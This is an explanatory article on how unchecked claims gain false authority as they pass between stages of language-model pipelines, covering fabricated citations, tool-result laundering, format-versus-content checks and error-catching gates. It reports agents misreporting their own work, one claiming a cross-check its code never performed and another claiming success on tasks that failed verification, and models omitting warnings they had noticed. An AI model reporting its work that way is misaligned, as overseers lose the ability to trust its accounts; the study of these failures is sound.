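# Verification status of intermediate outputs in multi-stage language model pipelines

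## What is the verification status of an intermediate output?

Many systems built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, split a task into steps that run in sequence. In such a system, called a *pipeline*, each step is a separate model call or an ordinary program that uses what earlier steps produced. Much of this intermediate text never reaches a person who could doubt it, as a chatbot user can doubt a reply.

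In a typical case, an automated literature review, a user asks what research has found on some question. The first *stage*, or step, searches for papers and returns a list. A second stage writes notes on them, a third turns the notes into a draft with references, and a fourth checks the draft. Anything a stage produces for a later stage, such as the list or the notes, is an *intermediate output*, and passing an output from one stage to the next is a *handoff*. The drafting stage often receives only the notes, not the papers, so it cannot distinguish a careful note from a careless one unless the note is marked to show which it is.

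Notes of this kind contain many *claims*, statements that can each be checked separately, such as that a paper exists, that it reports a trial, or that the trial found an effect. The *verification status* of a claim is whether a program, model or person (the *checker*) has checked it, against what, and with what result. A *status label* is an explicit mark that carries this information across a handoff. Without a label, the claim still has a status, but later stages don't receive it.

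Verification status belongs to individual claims, not to whole documents or systems. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, gives the example of an agent (a model that chooses its own actions) that runs telescope observations. Follow-up observations confirm or refute the agent's choice of where to point the telescope, but nothing in the system checks its interpretation of a spectrum. Both may appear in the same report.

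### Truth, confidence, provenance and format

A claim can be true even if nobody has checked it. Suppose the notes stage writes from the model's memory, without opening the paper, that a trial enrolled 412 patients, and that number is correct. The claim is still unchecked. If the model had written 421 instead, the note would have looked just as good and the drafting stage would have copied it just as readily. A checked claim can also be false, because a checker can faithfully compare it with a source that is itself wrong. A correct final answer does not show whether the intermediate outputs behind it were checked. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works on recording what agents do, points out that a correct answer does not reveal which evidence supported its claims.

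A model's confidence is its estimate of how likely it is to be right. Some models that predict protein shapes attach a useful confidence estimate to each part of the structure. But Ding and colleagues note that high confidence means only that similar predictions were often correct. A confident prediction can still be wrong, and the estimate doesn't show whether the case lies outside the model's experience. *PAGR* (2026), a mathematical framework for systems that retrieve documents for a language model, sets a rule that separates verification status from confidence. A statement is "base" if an admitted source directly supports it, "derived" if it follows from such statements by a recorded proof, and otherwise a "hypothesis". No score, similarity measure or model assertion can turn a hypothesis into a base or derived statement.

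*Provenance*, the record of where a claim came from and which steps it passed through, is easy to mistake for verification because it looks like evidence. Wang and colleagues separate what influenced an output from what supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting anything. They also grade provenance records by how the records were made. The software that runs the agent can log a step as it happens, a model or person can infer a connection afterwards, or the agent can declare one. They rate declared connections the weakest, and these include citations that a model writes into its own text.

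An accurate record of a source does not verify a claim about what the source says. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes academic search tools that retrieve papers from a known, bounded collection instead of relying on the model to generate complete citations, so the model cannot invent the details. This nearly eliminates the *fabricated citation*, a reference to a work that does not exist, but it does not prevent the *unsupported citation*, where the work is real but does not support the statement attached to it.

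Correct format is the weakest of the four. A reference can have an author, a year, a title and a link and still cite a paper that doesn't exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and found that 29 involved borrowed identifiers, often working links to unrelated papers. A program that tested only whether links open would accept the working ones. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to nonexistent papers from references to real papers with the wrong authors, year or other details. Both kinds fit the standard file format for bibliographies. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes an editorial with both kinds of error. One scholar told the site that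 the article attributed to him was "not something that I wrote".

The same goes for prose written as a methods section. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on deepseek-v4-pro that reported cataloguing 30 passages in one historical text and 14 in another as a cross-check on its numerical coding. The code it had run contained no such catalogue. A language model acting as judge gave the report full marks on every dimension without comparing it with the code, so the claim about the cross-check remained unchecked.

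### The four statuses

A claim is *unchecked* if no checker has tested it. It is *verified* if a checker compared it with stated evidence and found support, *refuted* if the checker found evidence against it, and *unresolved* if the checker found the evidence inconclusive.

Unchecked and unresolved claims call for different next steps, though people easily confuse them because both leave the reader without an answer. An unchecked claim needs a check. Repeating the same check on an unresolved claim is mostly wasted effort, so the pipeline needs another source, a human expert, or a draft that omits the claim. A system that labels both "unverified" loses the information that someone checked and found nothing decisive. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) avoids a related confusion by recording the completion of a check separately from its outcome. In its notation, V(g) = 1 means that a researcher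 has completed the required check on claim g. The outcome can still be positive, mixed or negative, so a completed check does not mean that the claim is verified. In one worked example, the completed check establishes that the claim lacks sufficient support.

Three of the four statuses have precedents in FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset for training and testing fact-checking programs. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by restating and altering sentences from Wikipedia. In a separate round, annotators who had not seen the original sentence labelled each claim SUPPORTED, REFUTED or NOTENOUGHINFO, using only the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. They chose NOTENOUGHINFO when no information in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim. Annotators judged every claim in FEVER, so it needs no label for unchecked claims, but the stages of a pipeline produce claims much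 faster than anyone tests them.

The FEVER guidelines also show how much a label depends on the rule behind it. Thorne and colleagues asked annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" NOTENOUGHINFO, although Wikipedia described her as a Colombian singer and most people would call the claim refuted. Their reasons were that a person can hold two citizenships and that annotators were not to use their own knowledge of the world. Even with written guidelines, agreement was good but well short of complete. On claims labelled by five annotators, it was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

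Later systems define "refuted" differently. *LLMpedia* (2026), which tests encyclopedia articles written by language models, instructs its checking model to answer "refuted" only when the evidence contains a positive statement that contradicts the claim. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the answer must be "insufficient". Its designers warn that without this rule, a careless checking model inflates the number of false claims. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) has a label REFUTE that also covers a thorough search that finds nothing to substantiate the claim. The same empty search could therefore yield "insufficient" in one system and REFUTE in the other. Either rule can be sensible. A long search of the right literature that finds no trace of a supposed consensus is some evidence against it, but a few retrieved web pages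 that never mention a person's birthplace are no evidence against a claim about it. A later stage that receives only the word "refuted" cannot determine which rule applied. Errors in checking can be large. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its earlier figure of 17% phantom references in AI surveys, which was an artefact of how it had extracted and classified them, and put the rate of fabrication at about 0.14%.

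"Verified" also has different meanings. In FEVER, a claim counts as supported if the opening section of a Wikipedia page supports it. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) labels a claim about a fictional company "validated" once outlets from two independent publisher families report it, so the label means that the claim has been corroborated. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) sorts an agent's claims by the kind of source behind them. If a claim cites an outside source, it checks whether the agent fetched that source. The statement that interest rates should rise "according to Reuters" passes if the log shows a visit to a Reuters page, regardless of the page's content.

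Even the strictest checks have this kind of limit. Ding and colleagues give the example of proof assistants, programs that check each step of a formal mathematical proof and reject invalid proofs, however persuasive. A proof assistant can establish that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement captures the conjecture the mathematician had in mind. The label "verified" on its own therefore gives a later stage little information, whereas "title, author and year match a library record" gives it a good deal, including that nobody has yet compared the cited work with the sentence that cites it.

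### One invented reference, stage by stage

In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), Ben Williamson, an education researcher and journal editor, describes finding in December 2025 that an author had cited a paper he never wrote, "Williamson, B. (2021). Education governance and datafication." The University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) reports that he came across multiple citations of the same nonexistent article. The invented reference is plausible. According to Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, which summarizes a study of this reference, such citations recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

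The constructed example below shows how a reference like this could pass through the four stages of a literature review pipeline. The search stage finds little in its database and adds an item from the model's memory, with an accurate warning.

| Stage | Text the stage receives |
|---|---|
| Search | "Find research on how data systems shape the governance of schools." |
| Notes | "Williamson, B. (2021). Education governance and datafication. (From memory, no lookup.)" |
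| Draft | "Source: Williamson 2021, Education governance and datafication. Finding: data systems increasingly steer school policy." |
| Check | "Williamson (2021) shows that data systems increasingly steer school policy." Reference list: "Williamson, B. (2021). Education governance and datafication." |

The notes stage drops the words "From memory, no lookup" because its template has fields for the source and the finding but none for a warning. With no paper to read, the stage fills the "finding" field with what a paper of that title would probably conclude. The notes now contain two unchecked claims, that the paper exists and that it reports this finding.

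The drafting stage makes no obvious mistake. The note it receives has the same form as a note on a real paper, and "shows that" is an ordinary way to write up a finding. The last stage then compares the citations in the text with the reference list, finds that every name and year matches, and passes the draft. This check verifies that the text and the list agree, but not that the paper exists. A reader who sees "references checked" will probably assume it covers both.

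The last stage could have checked the claim. If it had searched a library database for the title and found no match, the status of the paper's existence would have changed to unresolved, since databases have gaps. A message to Williamson would have changed it to refuted. In the version above, no stage checks the claim, yet its wording grows steadily firmer. This gain in standing without new evidence is called *laundering*. Warnings also disappear in this way outside pipelines. *LaunderBench* (2026) includes a false Wikipedia claim whose "citation needed" flag was missing from the pages that later repeated it.

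### How much of automated research is checked

Pipelines of this kind are now the usual design for automated research. Ding and colleagues searched for work published between 2023 and June 2026, added a few older systems for contrast, and read the papers behind 24 working systems in full. They classified 19 of the 24 as chaining several stages together or also feeding results back into the next round. The count is approximate because one person did the coding, and a second coder, who read only the abstracts of ten systems, agreed on the level of autonomy in half of them.

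The survey found that 20 of the 24 systems release their code, but only 9 release the random seeds or execution traces an outsider would need to reproduce a particular run. These figures measure what developers publish, and some developers may run checks that they do not report.

Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight levels by how hard it is for a system to pass without being right. Proof assistants are at the top, executable tests come second, and a model's own judgment is at the bottom. Of 26 coded works (the 24 systems and two studies), 16 use a language model as reviewer. Sixteen, including some of the same works, report a benchmark or task score. These scores are often mechanical, but they show that the system completed a task, not that each sentence in its report is correct. Seventeen works use human experts, and two test their results through real-world deployment or laboratory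 work.

The survey found no widely adopted literature review generator that certifies its references to be free of fabricated or misattributed works. Between the first and last stages, Ding and colleagues write, "outputs are trusted simply because a prior agent produced them." They cite an audit in which a research agent governed only by its instructions claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none had passed verification. The agent's claims matched the verification results only when the designers added *gates*, checks between stages that an output must pass before the next stage reads it.

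Better logging alone would not supply the missing statuses. Wang and colleagues observe that software can record which document a model opened and which tool it called, but that no log shows whether a document supports a claim, which someone or something has to judge. None of the 25 evaluation benchmarks in their catalogue tests the complete chain from source to final action. They built the catalogue by following citations from fifteen starting works, including FEVER, so they may have missed a benchmark that does.

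## Why do pipelines treat unchecked outputs as facts?

In the four-stage example above, an invented reference came to be treated as fact even though every stage worked roughly as designed. Research from 2026 points to three causes, all present in the example. Software often records whatever a tool returns as an observation. Pipelines often check an output's format instead of its content. And later stages are usually told to build on their input, with no sources to check it against and no place to record doubts.

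### A model's opinion can return as an observation

Agents alternate between generating text and calling *tools*, programs such as a search engine, a database or a calculator. The software that runs the agent executes each call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes what can go wrong when the tool is another language model. In its example, an agent running on gpt-5-mini has to suggest an action and can call a tool named risk_expert, described as "Assesses task risk". The tool only forwards the task to a second model, gpt-5.2, and asks for an assessment. If gpt-5.2 answers "High risk", the software stores the answer under the role "tool", as it would store a row from a database, and gpt-5-mini bases its recommendation on it. The pipeline therefore treats gpt-5.2's opinion as an observation,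 although nobody has looked at the task's schedule, budget or history.

Romanchuk and Bondar call this *semantic laundering*. To define it they use the philosophical term *warrant*, the justification that ties a claim to the world. A claim P has warrant if a chain of admissible inferences links it to observations:

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

O is the set of observations that ground P, and I is the set of inference rules that derive P from them. A step adds warrant only if it brings in an observation not already in O or a validated rule not already in I. A validated rule needs outside backing, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. Laundering occurs at a boundary (a tool call, an interface or a model) if a weakly warranted claim goes in and a strongly warranted one comes out, with no step in between that adds warrant. This definition makes sense if "strongly warranted" describes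 the standing that the system gives the claim, whatever its real support. Read literally, the definition describes something impossible, because a claim cannot gain warrant without a step that adds it.

A laundered claim may happen to be true, so laundering is different from error. Romanchuk and Bondar compare such claims to the cases philosopher Edmund Gettier published in 1963, in which a person's justified belief is true only by luck. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock is in a similar position. In a pipeline, however, the design produces this situation repeatedly.

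Their remedy is to sort tools by what their results can support:

| Tool class | What it does | Examples | Can its result count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reports the state of the outside world | Database query, sensor | Yes |
| Computation | Transforms existing observations by fixed rules | Sorting, filtering | Yes |
| Generator | Produces new statements | Language model | No |

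A companion specification, *Normative Admissibility Framework for Agent Speech Acts* (Romanchuk, 2026), turns the last row into a rule for software by requiring tool output that contains model-written text to carry the type INFERRED, never OBSERVED.

The classes apply to whole tools, which is too coarse for many results. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* gives the example of an agent that reports "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". The number can come directly from the mail program, while "about the deadline" may be the model's inference from the messages, so a single label on the sentence would be wrong for one of the two parts.

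A database can also return a guess as if it were a fact. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, describes an agent that reads a half-finished conversation, concludes that a customer is on the enterprise plan, and saves this to its memory store. Four days later, a new session looks up the customer and gets the note back with a record number and a timestamp. The store counts as an observer because it is a database, but it returned a guess. Bondar (2026) models the same loop formally in *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)*, which proposes cryptographically signing tool results. An exhaustive search of the model found that an agent with permission to write to a trusted source could get its own text back with a valid signature in three steps. Without that permission, the search covered 286 states and found no such path. A pipeline therefore needs to track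 who wrote a record as well as which tool fetched it.

### The self-licensing theorem

Romanchuk and Bondar go further and argue that, in a common kind of architecture, models will inevitably end up justifying their own claims. They call this *self-licensing*. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The agent's outputs and the tools' outputs belong to the same set of propositions, P, and the system treats them as interchangeable.
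2. The system accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. A function A decides whether the system may assert a claim outright, assert it only under stated conditions, or must decline to. Model-written claims may influence that decision.

The proof sketch follows one claim around the loop:

1. The agent's model, LLM₁, generates a claim p₁.
2. A tool T passes p₁ to a second model, LLM₂, and returns its answer, p₂ = T(LLM₂(p₁)).
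3. By the second assumption, p₂ is now an observation.
4. By the third assumption, p₂ is an input to A(p₁), the decision about the first claim.
5. Since p₂ belongs to P, a proposition of the same type as p₁ determines the status of p₁.
6. The same "epistemic process" produced both propositions, so p₁ owes its status to the process that generated it. The justification is circular.

They conclude that replacing LLM₂ with a better model does not help, because a better model still produces statements, not observations. They also conclude that a language model cannot soundly judge another's work if the system does not distinguish between their outputs. In their example, a second agent reads the first one's analysis and replies, "Analysis is correct, recommendation is justified". The software adds the reply to the claim's evidence and changes the claim's status to "validated", although neither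 agent has consulted anything new.

Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that the result holds only under its assumptions. They consider these typical of current agent software, citing the ReAct pattern and the LangChain and ToolOrchestra frameworks, but they did not survey how many pipelines satisfy them. If a designer labels generator output and keeps it out of O, the second assumption fails and the proof stops at step 3.

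The sketch also relies on more than its three assumptions. Step 2 requires a tool that contains a language model, so an agent whose only tool is a thermometer could meet all three assumptions without ever entering the loop. The third assumption says that model-written claims *may* influence a status, but step 4 requires that one does. The argument shows that nothing in such an architecture prevents self-licensing, which gives designers good reason to worry, but it does not show that self-licensing is "inevitable".

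The argument depends most on step 6, and none of the three assumptions states that p₁ and p₂ come from the same process. Romanchuk and Bondar treat any two language models as equivalent in this respect, which is reasonable if both answer from memory but much less so if the second model looks something up. Suppose a checker searches a library catalogue for a cited paper and returns what it found along with its verdict. The search result was not in O before, so by Romanchuk and Bondar's definition the step adds warrant. The verdict is still one model's reading of that result and may be mistaken, so the pipeline should pass on the retrieved evidence with the verdict to let a later checker examine both.

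Their sample code is stricter and rates everything from a generator as weak, with the comment "always weak, regardless of channel". The rule makes no exception for a checker whose error rate is known. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 claims reaching a checker are true, and it accepts 95% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. It accepts 760 true claims and 20 false ones, so an accepted claim has a 97% chance of being true, up from 80% before the check. If the checker tends to miss the same errors as the writer and accepts 90% of the false claims, it accepts 180 of them, and an accepted claim has only an 81% chance of being true. The value of a model's verdict thus depends on how well the model separates true claims from false ones, which people can measure.

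A language model's judgments can be good statistical evidence on a task where their accuracy has been measured. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-27B to judge whether an answer contained a false value that they had planted in search results. They compared 200 of its judgments with those of human annotators, and it agreed with the annotators' majority judgment in 98.5% of cases. The task was narrow, and accuracy on it does not carry over to harder ones. Romanchuk and Bondar would reply that their validated rules exclude random text generation, but sensors also make errors, and people trust a sensor because they have measured how often it is wrong.

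Bondar raises the more practical objection that a checker's "certified" label can become a new means of laundering, because a later stage may accept the label without information about the checker's accuracy. This real danger is a reason to record the checker and its error rate beside the verdict, but the verdict still has value.

### Does a tool result persuade a model more than plain text?

The theorem concerns how software classifies a result, not how much a model trusts it, and experimental results on trust are mixed. In August 2026, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 an artificial task in which it had to state the colour code assigned to an item or abstain. The conversation contained one planted, incorrect code. When the code appeared in a tool result, the model gave it as its answer in 14 of 24 trials. When it appeared in an earlier statement attributed to the model, the model gave it in none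 of the 22 trials that could be counted. In a repeat four days later, the model gave the planted code in 7 of 24 trials when it appeared in a tool result and in 0 of 24 when it appeared in the earlier statement. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0047), but the rate for tool results had halved since the first experiment.

In a third experiment, the user announced two records in advance, and both arrived in the same final message, one as a tool result and the other as ordinary text with the same fields. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it, and in all 60 when the ordinary text did. Tool packaging was therefore not necessary for the model to adopt the wrong code. The task's presentation of the text as a record to consult seems to have mattered more, though Bronder did not isolate the reason and tested only one model on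 one task.

Yang and colleagues tested the same question on six models and more realistic tasks. They altered correct tool results to contain false information and measured the *adoption rate*, the share of cases in which the false content reached the agent's final answer. For summaries written by a second language model, the rate was 39.0% when the summary arrived through a tool call, 36.7% when the user supplied it and 37.4% when it appeared under a heading for context. The models also adopted false search results at about the same rate whether they came from the user or a tool. For calculations, the models adopted 40.2% of the wrong results that came from a program they had run, but only 1.8% of the same results when the user supplied them. The models' access to tools also differed between the conditions, so the way the results were presented may not explain the whole gap.

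Text can gain credibility by passing through a tool, but this may not be the main way written claims gain it. Models often accept a passage supplied as material for the task, whether or not it came from a tool. Software can still record an unchecked claim as a fact. If a program stores "High risk" as an observation, any later program that reads the stored type will act on it as an observation, even if the model treated the claim as doubtful.

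The evidence conflicts on whether better models solve the problem. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a graph neural network, a program that classifies items by their links to one another. The agents adopted its output wholesale, and those with stronger language models did so more completely. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted less false content across the 14 models in their main experiment, though not with every tool. They also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on some of the search questions, and all four adopted the planted answer roughly half the time. On questions the models could answer correctly without searching, the rate was still 33% to 40%.

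### Valid format can pass for sound content

Pipelines commonly test the format of data at each handoff, because a program can only use input that arrives in the form it expects. The test is automatic and takes little compute, but it is easy to mistake a pass for evidence that the content is correct. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, *Tools* (2026) recommends that the receiving program check structured results against a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of value each must hold. In its weather example, the temperature must be a number, so a reading of 22.5 degrees passes, but so would an implausible reading of 60 degrees in Oslo in January. Results can also carry an error flag, which shows whether the call failed. If a tool runs normally but returns an invented answer, the flag is the same as for a correct answer.

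*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, August 2026) measured the gap between how well outputs are formatted and how sound they are. Rahman tested the model GLM-5.2 on 60 cases based on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Each case had four versions of the evidence: one clean, one compressed so that it lost detail, as a summary might, one missing required items, and one containing noise and contradictions. Each version went through three stages: a decision stage assessed the case, an audit stage looked for problems in the evidence and the decision, and an escalation stage tried to correct them. Of the 720 model calls, 713 left usable records.

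Rahman scored each output on format and on *stage success*. The format was valid if a program could read the output and find every required field. The output was a stage success if it also contained a positive "validity judgment", a field that GLM-5.2 filled in.

| Evidence | Valid format: decision | Valid format: audit | Valid format: escalation | Stage success (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
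| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% | 51%, 52%, 42% |
| Compressed | 85% | 80% | 72% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Items missing | 58% | 68% | 53% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Noisy and conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

When the evidence was worse, the share of well-formed outputs rose in all nine comparisons, and stage success fell to zero. A designer who monitored only format would have concluded that the pipeline was working better.

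The zeros mean that GLM-5.2 never gave a positive validity judgment when the evidence was degraded. With clean evidence, every well-formed output included one. The zeros do not show that the model confidently gave wrong answers, because no person judged whether the answers were right. In this experiment the warning had its own field in the output, so a gate that read that field would have stopped all the damaged cases, while a gate that tested only format would have passed them.

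The audit stage flagged degraded evidence in all 141 of its well-formed outputs on damaged cases, although six also carried a marker for false assurance. But none of the 112 well-formed escalation outputs on such cases recorded a recovery. Rahman did not test whether a further search or a human reviewer would have helped, so the result applies only to this escalation stage.

The experiment also does not show that bad evidence improves formatting. About half of the outputs failed the format test even with clean evidence, so the pass rate had plenty of room to rise. For the cases with missing items, the rise was small enough to be consistent with no change. Rahman suggests that a model with less evidence may have less to fit into the required fields, but did not test this. The experiment was also a single run of one model. It is still enough to show that the two measures can move in opposite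 directions, so one cannot be used in place of the other.

### Later stages are told to continue and have little to check against

Dividing a task into stages means giving each stage a limited job. A drafting stage is instructed to turn notes into prose, and it would do that job badly if it stopped to question every note. In Bronder's experiments, for example, the prompt instructed Claude Opus 5 to treat the statements it received "as available context", follow the answer format exactly and give no explanation. The only permitted answers were three colour names and ABSTAIN. Bronder points out that a model that repeats the planted code under these conditions may simply be doing the task competently.

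A stage often cannot check its input because it does not have the source. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to summarise three documents by sending each to a second model, which returned five sentences and none of the original text. In one altered summary, *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer design behind modern language models, described a Transformer built on convolution, an older technique, instead of attention. On average, the 14 models carried such false claims into their final summaries in 40.1% of cases. They did so more often for papers published after their training data ended, as one would expect if a model without the source can rely only on what it already knows.

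The rate was far higher when agents relied on another model's reading report to answer questions about a long document. False claims in the report reached the final answer 94.7% of the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without any tool, the agents adopted the false claim in 91.9% of cases.

Telling a stage to be careful does little if it has no new evidence to check. Yang and colleagues added an instruction to verify conflicting results through further tool calls. For summaries by a second model, this lowered the adoption rate only from 39.0% to 35.2%. They had written the summaries in advance, so asking the second model again probably brought no new evidence. In Bronder's tests, when Claude Opus 5 had an independent and reliable tool for checking the code, it used the tool in all 144 conversations and never adopted a wrong code in the 96 that contained one. The check was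 free and the instructions invited it, so this result is close to a best case, but it suggests access to a source matters more than a general warning.

Pipelines also need a place to record doubt about an output. In the Model Context Protocol, the standard annotations on a tool result cover its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed. The protocol has no dedicated field for how the result was produced or whether anyone checked it. Its type definitions in the Go programming language reserve a property for additional metadata, so a developer could attach a status label there. But the protocol does not require one, and a receiving program that does not expect the label can ignore it.

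A missing field is only part of the explanation, because models often leave out doubts even when they have room to include them. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that two Qwen models wrote before adopting a wrong calculation. That reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct number in 64% to 73%. Yet across all 14 models, when an agent adopted false content from a search or a calculation, its final answer included a warning only 4.2% of the time. Muse Glimmer-30B produced most of those warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5%. A later stage that received only an answer without a warning would have had no sign of any conflict mentioned in the earlier model's reasoning.

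## What happens to an error as it passes from stage to stage?

A stage that accepts a false claim may calculate with it, summarise it, explain it or leave it out, but it rarely just copies it. Two 2026 studies that followed errors through a pipeline seem to disagree about what happens to them. In one, errors became harder to find at later stages. In the other, a score for false and unsupported content fell by about a third between the first and third models. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things.

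### From a wrong number to an approved report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a four-stage pipeline for analysing companies' financial filings. The Researcher extracts figures, the Analyst computes changes and ratios from them, the Writer produces a report of 300 to 500 words, and the Reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each stage after the Researcher receives only the previous stage's text, so it cannot consult the filing.

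Their main example concerns Boeing's cost of goods sold, the direct cost of making what the company sells. The Researcher reports $71.2 billion instead of the true figure, $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the previous year. The Writer describes "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer approves the result as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

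By this point the error has produced several further claims. An increase of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure was right, the true cost fell by about 4%, and the report explains an increase that never happened. To correct the report, someone would have to replace the first number, recalculate the percentage and remove the explanation. This extra work is a good reason to catch errors early, whatever the detection statistics show.

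Singh and Pawar measured how easily such errors can be found by running the pipeline on 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of expert-written questions and answers about real filings. GPT-4o-mini ran all four stages. A program planted 346 errors in the Researcher's output, two or three per question, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two checkers then examined the output of every stage. GPT-4o acted as a financial auditor without access to the correct figures. A number matcher, an ordinary program, compared each figure with reference values, which included the Researcher's output from before the errors were planted.

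| Output examined | Errors found by GPT-4o | By the number matcher | By at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both checkers' ability to find errors dropped most between the Researcher and the Analyst, where plain figures turn into calculations. The Reviewer made little difference. In the final reports, 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) were missed by both checkers.

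Singh and Pawar describe these 82 errors as surviving undetected, but some may no longer have been in the report, since a short report leaves out many figures and a checker cannot flag a number that isn't there. A later experiment in the same study, with Gemini 2.5 Flash running the pipeline, tracked whether the planted values were still present. Without any checks, 96.8% of them appeared in the Researcher's output, 92.2% in the Analyst's, 65.9% in the Writer's and 60.7% in the final report.

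If the GPT-4o-mini pipeline lost errors at a similar rate, GPT-4o found about 84% of the errors still present at the end, compared with 74% at the start. This comparison is rough because the pipelines used different models, and because a wrong number can disappear from the text while a percentage calculated from it remains. Even so, the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% includes both errors that disappeared and errors that became harder to recognise, and the study does not separate them.

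Better models found more of the errors. In the Researcher's output, Llama 3 70B found 51.4%, DeepSeek-V3.2 found 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0%. Singh and Pawar attribute the remaining misses to the checker not having the filing, without which it can judge only whether a figure is plausible. Their results fit this explanation. The models found 71% to 98% of the wrong percentages, which often looked odd, but only 49% to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts. Singh and Pawar also project from the decline above that Qwen3.5 would find just 60% to 65% of errors in the final report, but they did not measure this.

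### Do gates work because they come early?

The same study then compared three versions of the Gemini pipeline. The first had no checks, and the second ran a number matcher on the finished report. The third used the matcher as a gate at each of the three handoffs and passed its corrections to the next stage.

| Result | No checks | End check | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
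| Reports without such errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether the pipeline has one. The gates clearly helped, but the experiment cannot show that timing was the reason, because the gates both ran earlier than the end check and could trigger repairs. The end check could detect errors but not correct them, because no stage came after it. A fair test of timing would let the end check return the report to the Writer with the right figures.

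The end check could not alter a report, so the first two versions produced their reports in the same way. The 2.3-point difference in surviving errors is therefore probably variation between runs, and so are the differences in quality. The gates appear to lower quality by half a point compared with the end check, but the first two versions differ by 0.28, which is more than the 0.23 between the gates and no checks.

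The quality score is also a poor measure of how well the gates work. It depends on internal consistency, not on whether the figures are correct, so a fluent report about a nonexistent cost increase can outscore an accurate report with a gap in it. Such gaps appeared in 87 of the 266 cases in which a gate caught an error, because the wrong value was suppressed but the next stage failed to use the correction. Singh and Pawar suggest giving that stage the correct value directly instead of an annotation to follow.

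The gates worked under favourable conditions because they had reference values to compare with. They rejected a correct value only once in 266 interventions. A pipeline in ordinary use would first have to find the right figure in the filing, and it might pick the wrong year or the wrong line. Smaller errors would also be harder to catch. The gates accepted anything within 2% of the reference value, and the experiment did not test errors below 5%.

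### Can the gates' miss rates be multiplied?

Singh and Pawar model the pipeline as a Markov process, in which an error's next step depends only on its current form. Each gate k has an escape rate, s_k, the share of errors that it misses. For a pipeline with n stages and a gate at every handoff, they calculate the chance that an error survives as

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁

The three gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, so their escape rates were 0.246, 0.483 and 0.893. The product is

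0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

or 10.6%. The measured survival rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to gates that missed values after rounding, unit conversion or changes of format.

A more basic problem is that the formula multiplies the published rates, which cover all 346 errors, including those an earlier gate had already caught. Multiplication gives the right answer only if each rate covers just the errors that every earlier gate missed.

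The counts show how much this matters. The first gate caught 261 errors and missed 85. The second caught 179 and the third caught 37, yet all three together caught only 266 different errors. The two later gates therefore found just five errors that the first had missed. If the second gate had caught 51.7% of the 85, as the formula assumes, it would have found about 44. The correct calculation multiplies the share that passed the first gate by the share of those that also passed the other two:

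85/346 × 80/85 = 80/346 = 0.231

23.1% of the errors passed every gate, more than twice the predicted 10.6%. This is to be expected when all the gates use the same matcher. If it cannot connect "71200" with "$71.2B" at the first gate, it will probably fail at the second too. The study's prediction that 8% to 12% of errors would survive a six-stage pipeline with gates relies on the same multiplication, so it is probably too low.

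The final reports still contained 56 of the errors (16.2%), fewer than the 80 that passed every gate. At least 24 uncaught errors must therefore have disappeared, presumably because a stage omitted the number. The formula has no term for omission, so its result describes neither the errors that passed the gates nor those that reached the reader.

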